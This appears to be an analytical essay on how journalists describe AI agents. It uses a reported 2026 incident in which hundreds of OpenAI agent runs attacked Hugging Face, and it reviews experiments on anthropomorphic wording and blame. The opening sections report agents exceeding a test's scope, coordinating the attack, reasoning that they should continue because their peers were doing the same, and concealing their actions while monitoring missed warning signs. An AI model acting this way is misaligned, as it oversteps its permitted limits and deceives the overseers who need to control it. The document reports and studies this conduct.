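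Some evidence suggests that the agents conspired. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope but that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Agents also concealed some of what they had done. But human conspirators usually have aims of their own, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. "Coordinated" is safer because it describes the exchange of messages without implying guilt.

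Axios went further than PolitiFact, with headings such as "They built an organization" and "They sacrificed their own". The word "sacrifice" comes from the agents' messages, where one agent wrote that its usefulness might already be near zero and added, "Sacrifice rational." Repeating the word in a heading goes beyond reporting the program's output, because it adopts the program's description of itself.

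The headline of Tuquero's article includes the phrase "without any input from humans", but the article defines agents as completing "tasks directed by humans" and states that OpenAI reduced the guardrails. People had supplied the test, the tools and the settings, so the headline is right only in the narrow sense that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or approved each step. The introduction to the NewsHour segment states more accurately that the agents hacked another company "without being told to do so".

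Grammar adds to the impression that no people took part. Tuquero writes that the agents "found a way to get online" but "were given a test to solve". Brangham says they "were being put through a series of tests". Active verbs describe what the agents did, while the passive leaves out the employees who gave them the tests. Writing "OpenAI gave the agents a test" would correct this without adding words.

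### What "around 700 agents" counts

News reports on the Hugging Face breach first described one attacker and later hundreds. On 16 July Hugging Face described the attack as the work of "an autonomous AI agent system". The Axios headline *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) attributed the breach to a single model, although OpenAI's statement that day referred to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. By September Tuquero was writing both that two models "powered the agent" and that around 700 agents took part.

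These numbers can all be roughly right because they are counts of different things. One model can run in any number of loops at once. Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents "in separate sandboxes" (closed-off computing environments) used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. An agent here is apparently one run of the loop in its own sandbox. Axios' August article supports this reading. It mentions agents near the end of their "runs" and describes one that passed its work to a successor as its computing budget ran low. The investigators' method would presumably count those two runs as two agents, though a manager might regard their work as one job.

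The 700 are therefore not models, and probably not separate configurations either, since OpenAI could start hundreds of agents with the same instructions and tools. They may not all have been running at once, because the total covers several days. The total is also approximate, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to search the records, and those agents sometimes missed evidence.

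Tuquero also counts agents by job. She writes that one person can have several, perhaps one that summarises emails and another that prepares a daily news digest. If both programs started afresh every morning, counting each run as a separate agent would give 14 a week.

Boris Mann's comparison of "11 AI agents" to eleven spreadsheets applies well to reports that count agents. A spreadsheet can hold a shopping list or a bank's accounts, so the number of spreadsheets doesn't show how much they do. Subagents make the count even less informative. Anthropic, quoted by Willison, says its research product starts three to five subagents at a time, but early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple query. A higher count in those versions reflected wasted work, not a better product.

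The Hugging Face count is more informative because its units are similar. Each agent had its own sandbox, and all of them worked on the same test in the same week. Since 700 agents joined the attack, it was not a single freak run, and OpenAI's monitoring seems to have missed warning signs in hundreds of places. Axios reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. The agents on the board exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, or roughly 58 each.

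The count is weaker evidence of how likely an agent is to join such an attack by itself. The 700 agents could read each other's messages, so their decisions weren't independent, and one agent's proposal may have influenced many others. "About 700 runs of OpenAI's models" would be clearer than "700 agents", which can sound like 700 separate individuals.

### The shortage of everyday words

Reporters have a reasonable defence for describing agents in human terms. When Brangham raised the warnings against this, Marcus answered that "we don't necessarily have everyday vocabulary for talking about these things" without slipping into such language. Brangham later said "rogue agents" and immediately added that he knew the term might not be appropriate.

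The critics' own wording supports Marcus. Klonick denies that AI went rogue, yet she writes that the models "escaped", and her article's title refers to an AI that "hacked its way out". Marcus said that OpenAI "just let these things loose", as if they were animals, but he made OpenAI the subject of the sentence.

Marcus doesn't accept every human comparison, however. On the day of the broadcast, he criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's "plain English" version of the events, which described three successive "secret AI civilizations" (Marcus, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*).

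His defence works better for some words than for others. It is hard to describe an agent's work without verbs such as "try", "find" and "choose", which engineers use too. But a reporter can replace "conspired" with "coordinated", and "they knew they were breaking the rules" with "they wrote that the attack was outside the test's scope", and readers will understand just as easily.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that human words for agents are useful because treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour better than treating them as mere text generators. During the attack, some agents planned while others carried out the plans, and some argued or refused to cooperate, none of which would seem strange to someone who expects human-like behaviour. He adds that people say Amazon "wants" something without believing that a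 company has feelings.

This is a good argument for words like "cooperate" and "refuse", although explaining behaviour afterwards is easier than predicting it. The comparison with Amazon is weaker when it comes to responsibility. Readers know that people run Amazon and can answer for what it "wants", but a report about what an agent wanted may never mention who runs it.

In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 column for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, Davis argues that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI and calls for replacements. New terms would take years to become familiar, and reporters would have to explain those too. In the meantime, adding facts would help a good deal. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the AP also advises journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

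### One sentence rewritten

Suppose a news story about an invented hotel chain begins like this:

> A rogue AI agent deleted thousands of hotel bookings on Tuesday without any input from humans.

With a few more facts, the reporter could write:

> On Tuesday, an AI agent that Larkfield Hotels had told to remove duplicate bookings deleted 4,000 valid ones. The agent runs on the language model Orrin 2, and the company had let it use a deletion tool without an employee's approval.

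The second version keeps the word "agent" but adds the company, the task, the tool, the lack of approval and the model. It leaves out "rogue" because the agent may have broken no restriction and only misjudged which bookings were duplicates. It is more than twice as long, which is a drawback on the radio or in a push notification, but a headline such as "Larkfield's AI agent deletes 4,000 bookings" is short and still names the company.

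Naming Larkfield doesn't settle who is to blame, because the maker of Orrin 2 may have promised that the model could do this safely. Ahmed quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer or the end user could be responsible, and everyone says they don't yet know. Reports that state what each company did help readers judge such excuses.

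Reporters often don't have these facts on the first day. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it couldn't name the company or the models behind the agents. A reporter could still have written that Hugging Face didn't know who was running the agents, which would at least have told readers that someone was running them.

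## Whether the wording changes what people believe

The rewritten sentence about Larkfield Hotels gives readers more facts, but that doesn't prove the original would have misled them. Much of the criticism of the word "agent" assumes that it would. Loose wording could lead people to overrate what a system can do, to underrate it because they have heard it is "just a loop", or to hold the wrong party responsible when something goes wrong. These errors call for different evidence, and researchers have studied some much more than others.

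### A narrow meaning to retreat to

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) give the most developed version of the complaint in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy, when one word has several related meanings, is usually harmless, but they argue that AI researchers often give an everyday word a narrow technical meaning while its everyday associations remain. In technical use, they write, an agent is typically a program that maps inputs to outputs, perhaps in a loop, whereas an agent in ordinary speech acts by itself, deliberates, has intentions and sometimes bears moral responsibility.

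People outside the field hear the everyday meaning of "agent". Companies and researchers gain from this, because a machine that deliberates attracts more customers, investors and headlines than a program that repeats a cycle. If someone objects that the program doesn't deliberate, the speaker can answer that "agent" only ever meant a program that repeats a cycle. LaCroix and colleagues call this use of a word strategic polysemy, and they coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for its manipulative form. Glosslighting is using technical terms to "evoke familiar meanings" while keeping a specialised definition to fall back on if those meanings are challenged.

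Their main example for "agent" is Google's statement that agents "have a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt". They reply that an agentic system is, in practice, "simply a loop". Their account of the loop is close to Willison's definition, but they use it to argue that the word overstates what these systems do. They concede in a footnote that "agent" has a legitimate technical history in reinforcement learning, robotics and decision theory. They object to switching between that meaning and the everyday one.

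Google's sentence is a weak example of the pattern because it openly claims autonomy and learning. If the agents don't learn, the sentence is false under any technical definition of "agent". Google's office software is a better example, since Google used the word "agents" in the launch announcement and "flows" in the instructions. If a customer complained that the product only follows a preset sequence, Google could refer them to the instructions. Even this defense is hypothetical, since LaCroix and colleagues don't name a company that has used it over the word "agent".

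LaCroix and colleagues are also inconsistent about intent. They first describe strategic polysemy as something a speaker intends, but later write that a speaker can sincerely mean only one of the meanings. On the later account, it is enough that misunderstanding is foreseeable and that institutions reward the ambiguity. This makes the charge easier to bring against a whole industry, because nobody has to prove what a marketing department intended, but the charge then depends heavily on whether audiences do misunderstand. LaCroix and colleagues regard that as practically certain among non-experts, and say that scare quotes and footnotes don't excuse anyone who keeps using such words. They offer headlines as illustrations but no experiment with readers.

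### What people think of when they hear "AI"

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Agents were not among the answers that at least 3% of people gave. This suggests that agents were not central to most Americans' idea of AI early that year, before the Hugging Face coverage, though someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may still know what an agent is. About half of the adults didn't use chatbots, so they had little experience that could correct a wrong impression.

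Other surveys use the word without asking what people take it to mean. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) gave participants a definition of "AI agent" and showed them pictures of chatbots and robots before asking any questions. This made the answers easier to compare but replaced the participants' own understanding of the term. In April 2026 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how much they would be comfortable letting an AI agent spend on shopping without their final approval. Some may have pictured a chatbot that recommends shoes and others a program with their card details, so they may have been answering different questions.

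A better survey would ask people to explain in their own words what an AI agent is, then show them a few products and ask which are AI agents. Without such answers, nobody can say how many people understand "agent" in the everyday sense that LaCroix and colleagues worry about.

### An experiment with 815 readers

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of anthropomorphic language, which is wording that attributes human characteristics or actions to a machine. They collected 900 responses from people in the United States whose main language was English, and kept the 815 from people who got at least seven of nine reading-comprehension questions right. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three published articles.

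Of the 815 people, 718 read neutral explainers about either LLMs or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. The researchers had edited each set of articles into a human-like version and a plain one, with the same facts in both. For example, the human-like version about LLMs says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The other 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which compares AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers used these "Doomsday" articles to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

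Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data, if there is no effect) / P(data, if there is an effect)

A value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. Someone who had considered both hypotheses equally likely should then put the probability of no effect at 5/6, or about 83%. A value near 1 means that the data barely favor either hypothesis. The method suits this question because it can provide evidence that there is no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. The result depends partly on the size of effect the researchers assume for the hypothesis that there is one, so they repeated the analysis with smaller and larger assumed effects and got generally similar results.

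The questions covered five topics:

| Topic | Example of a question | Human-like compared with plain wording | Change after the Doomsday text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for harm | Who is most responsible when a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours: the user, the company behind it or the AI? | Evidence of no effect | Evidence of no change for the user and the company, unclear for the AI |
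| Loss of control | Might people become unable to turn off advanced AI? | Evidence of no effect | Unclear |
| Replacement of workers | Will AI be as good as human doctors in 10–20 years? | Evidence of no effect, except for an unclear result on teachers' competence | Evidence of no change in the combined score |
| Safety testing | Can testing prevent harmful uses of AI? | Evidence of no effect | Less confidence in testing |
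| Effect on society | Is AI's impact positive or negative? | Evidence of no effect | More negative views |

The third column combines the texts about both technologies and covers 13 measures, 12 of which favoured no effect. For the LLM texts alone, seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, again on teachers' competence, weakly favoured an effect. With 13 measures, one weak result could easily be chance. The evidence that the Doomsday text changed views of AI's effect on society was much stronger, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000.

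Participants also described a picture of a person talking with a chatbot, once before reading and once after. People who had read the Doomsday text used more human-like language the second time. Whether an explainer used human-like or plain wording made no clear difference, so there is little sign that reading one text leads people to use such wording themselves.

The study has important limits. Everyone read the texts in one sitting, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could build up over years of headlines. The explainers were neutral, but the disputed uses of "agent" come from sales pages and reports of break-ins. The study also didn't test the word "agent" in either set of texts. People may react differently to a program that spends money than to one that suggests films.

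The Doomsday comparison is also less reassuring than it looks. It shows that one session can change opinions about AI's effect on society, and probably about safety testing. But the text didn't clearly change views on responsibility or loss of control, so those may be hard to change with any reading of this length. For safety testing, the researchers asked different questions before and after, so the questions themselves could explain part of the apparent drop in confidence. The comparison between the two kinds of wording avoids that problem because both groups answered the same questions.

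### Overrating what a system can do

Two earlier experiments examined trust in products. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two personal assistants. In each pair, one product was randomly given a human-like description and the other a plain one. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the one with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51%), which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

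One of the four kinds of human-like wording in the study was "agency", which describes the product itself as monitoring, collecting or choosing. This wording made people more likely to choose the personal assistants and less likely to choose the drones. Another kind of human-like wording also made people more likely to choose the assistants, so the type of product may matter more than the verbs. In their comments, many participants said they had picked whichever product could do less damage. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people."

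Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, compared two labels for AI in cars. Their 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The label made no detectable difference to how competent people thought the technology was or whether they intended to use it. People in the "trustworthy" group were more likely to agree that the technology cares about their well-being, but they had also read that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", which may have caused the difference.

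The same group also expected the technology to be slightly easier to learn, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and this was one of eight such questions. If the questions were independent and the label had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

These experiments can show whether wording raises or lowers people's opinions, and mostly it didn't, but not whether those opinions were too high to begin with. The products in Inie and colleagues' study don't exist, so there is no true level of ability to compare with people's trust. The predictions about doctors that Hou and colleagues collected can't be checked for at least a decade. Air AI's customers clearly did overrate a product, but they had read specific false claims about what it could do, so their case is weak evidence about the effect of a noun.

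### Underrating a system that is "just a loop"

LaCroix and colleagues write that an agentic system appears to take initiative because it calls a model repeatedly. This describes the mechanism accurately, but a reader could conclude that such a system can't do anything its developers didn't plan, which the attack on Hugging Face shows is false.

The attack doesn't show how many people make this mistake. The closest evidence is from the experiment by Hou and colleagues. People who read the plain wording changed their views on whether humans could lose control of AI no differently from people who read the human-like wording. So avoiding human terms doesn't seem to make readers complacent, at least after one session. However, the plain texts weren't dismissive. No text in the study described a model as "just" or "simply" something, and the plain one about LLMs still mentions "runaway success".

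In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest "agentic tool" as a middle course. They use it for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. The term conveys that the system acts, but doesn't imply that it has human-like intentions. That doesn't mean it would give people more accurate beliefs, and one experiment on blame suggests that mentioning an "agentic tool" can have its own effects.

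### Misplacing responsibility

The evidence that wording matters is stronger for responsibility. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, come closest to testing the word "agent" itself. They studied reactions to AI-made art after a portrait sold at Christie's for $432,000. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how human-like it seemed, which in turn affected how people assigned responsibility. But they changed the language about the AI generally, which may involve much more than one noun. People's reactions to a painting program in 2020 may also be a poor guide to their reactions to software that handles refunds today.

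*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) used a story in which a system called "Dr. AI" gives dangerous health advice. One version presented the AI as an agent and the other as an instrument. This affected how much responsibility people assigned to the AI and to the company that made it. "Agent" here is a grammatical role, so a writer can produce the effect without using the word. In an example from Freire and colleagues, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as an intentional speaker.

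Petersen and Almor changed the wording of the incident that people then judged, while readers in the 815-person study by Hou and colleagues judged short scenarios unrelated to the articles they had read. This difference could explain why Hou and colleagues found that wording had no effect on responsibility. Both results would make sense if wording affects how people judge the case it describes but not how they judge other cases. For example, the plain text about recommendation systems repeatedly says that companies predict and influence what people buy, yet its readers assigned developers no more responsibility in the later scenarios. This suggests that how reporters describe an incident matters more than the general vocabulary of their AI coverage.

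The facts in the account also have large effects. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, and varied how much of the plan came from the user. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100, separately for each party:

| What happens in the story | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the user |
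|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI sets itself a goal of gaining power and decides to hack | 73 | 49 |
| The user asks for money, an LLM plans the hack and an "agentic tool" carries it out | 70 for the LLM, 79 for the tool | 28 |

Blame shifts most when the AI chooses the means, and almost no further when it also chooses the goal. A headline that leaves out who decided what could therefore greatly change how readers assign blame. The last row is closer to a change of wording, because the user does the same thing as in the second row but the story divides the system into two parts. Blame for the user still drops from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many participants a story mentions.

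In another version of the story, the company that developed the system had failed to test it for safety. Participants then thought the company had caused the theft about as much as the AI that carried it out. They blamed the user less, but their judgement of the AI hardly changed. So people hold a developer responsible when they are told what it did. This supports the advice to name companies in news stories, although these participants learned about a specific failure, not just a name.

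These participants were not obviously mistaken. The user in the second row asked only for money, and it seems fair to blame that user less than one who ordered a hack. But a program can't pay the money back. People feel that the AI is responsible, but only humans and organisations can face the consequences, a mismatch that Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call an "accountability wedge" in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*.

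### The label "AI employee"

Wiles and colleagues tested whether a label changes what people do. They gave finance and human resources managers 20 minutes to review the same set of documents, which contained errors. They told one group that the drafts came from an AI tool the managers had used, another that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee. Among all 813 managers in the final sample, the label had no detectable effect on any of the main results.

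The wording did have an effect among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Those who thought an AI employee had written the drafts scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point measure of review accuracy than those who thought a tool had, a drop of 16%. When dividing 100 points of responsibility, they gave themselves about 9 fewer and the AI about 8 more. They were also more likely to ask for another review, even though asking could cost them money. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles gave the example of a spreadsheet called Steve and said that people who use the name might come to believe "that Steve made a mistake".

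The subgroup was small. In the initial survey, 23% of managers worked at such companies. If the share was similar in the experiment, the subgroup had only about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. ALEX-3 had a name, six months on the team and a place on the organisation chart, while the tool had none of these. The study is good evidence that treating AI like an employee in several ways at once can weaken checking where people already take such treatment seriously. It can't show that the word "employee" does so by itself, and it didn't test "agent" against "tool".

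Some summaries made the result sound more general than it was. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which employs three of the four researchers, reported in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but did not mention that the average effect was negligible. Fortune (2026) wrote that the practice was "making human employees worse at their jobs". Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for an MIT research initiative, does state that the overall differences were statistically insignificant.

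When a coding agent has helped to write a change, the record may include a label that begins "Co-authored-by". *(No) Separation of Concerns* suggests future research on whether such labels affect how carefully people review the code.

### How to test the word itself

An experiment on the word "agent" would have to change only the noun. Participants could read a short description of the shop's refund system that calls it an "AI agent", an "AI assistant", an "AI tool" or "G0034". The name "G0034" comes from the AI researcher Drew McDermott. LaCroix and colleagues recount that in the 1970s he advised programmers to give parts of their programs meaningless names and then see whether they could convince anyone that those parts understood anything.

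All four versions would have to use the same verbs and state the same facts. Past experiments have varied considerably in their wording. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) lists studies of automated decisions whose participants read about "a computer program", "a well-trained algorithm" or a computer "capable of artificial intelligence". Differences between the results of such studies could come from the terms as well as the systems.

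Half of each group would also learn what the system's tools can change, when it needs an employee's approval, and that the shop chose these settings. This would show whether a few facts cancel out the effect of the label. The system should be a real one that the researchers have already tested, so that the questions have correct answers:

- **Ability:** Participants estimate how many of 100 requests with a mistyped order number the system will settle correctly. If the true figure is 80, a guess of 95 overrates it and a guess of 60 underrates it. The researchers would need to look at individual errors as well as the average, because if half the people guess 95 and half guess 65, the average is exactly right and everyone is wrong.
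- **Responsibility:** Participants learn that the system has paid a stranger for a lamp. They divide 100 points of blame among the shop, the software's maker, the model's maker, the customer and the system. They also say who should bear the loss, since someone can blame the program and still expect the shop to pay.
- **Checking:** Participants decide how many of the system's next 20 refunds to inspect, at a small cost for each inspection and a larger one for each mistake they miss.
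- **Perceived agency:** Participants rate from 0 to 100 how far the system can "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control". These questions come from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors that asked them about generative AI in general.

At the end, participants would explain in their own words what the noun they had read means. Asking earlier could make them think about the noun more than a normal reader would.

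The experiment would need to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two labels, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per label is about:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting a small difference of *d* = 0.2 requires 392 people per label, or about 1,570 for all four. Detecting half that difference requires four times as many. Hou and colleagues had 175 and 162 people in their two LLM groups, so they could have missed an effect that would matter across a population. To test whether small effects accumulate, some participants could return weekly for a month to read another text with the same noun.

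If "agent" raised people's estimates only when they lacked the facts about tools and approval, writers could keep the word and add those facts. If the estimates stayed too high even with the facts, writers would have a strong reason to use a different word. If people who read about G0034 gave the same answers as everyone else, critics would do better to focus on what companies claim their agents can do.
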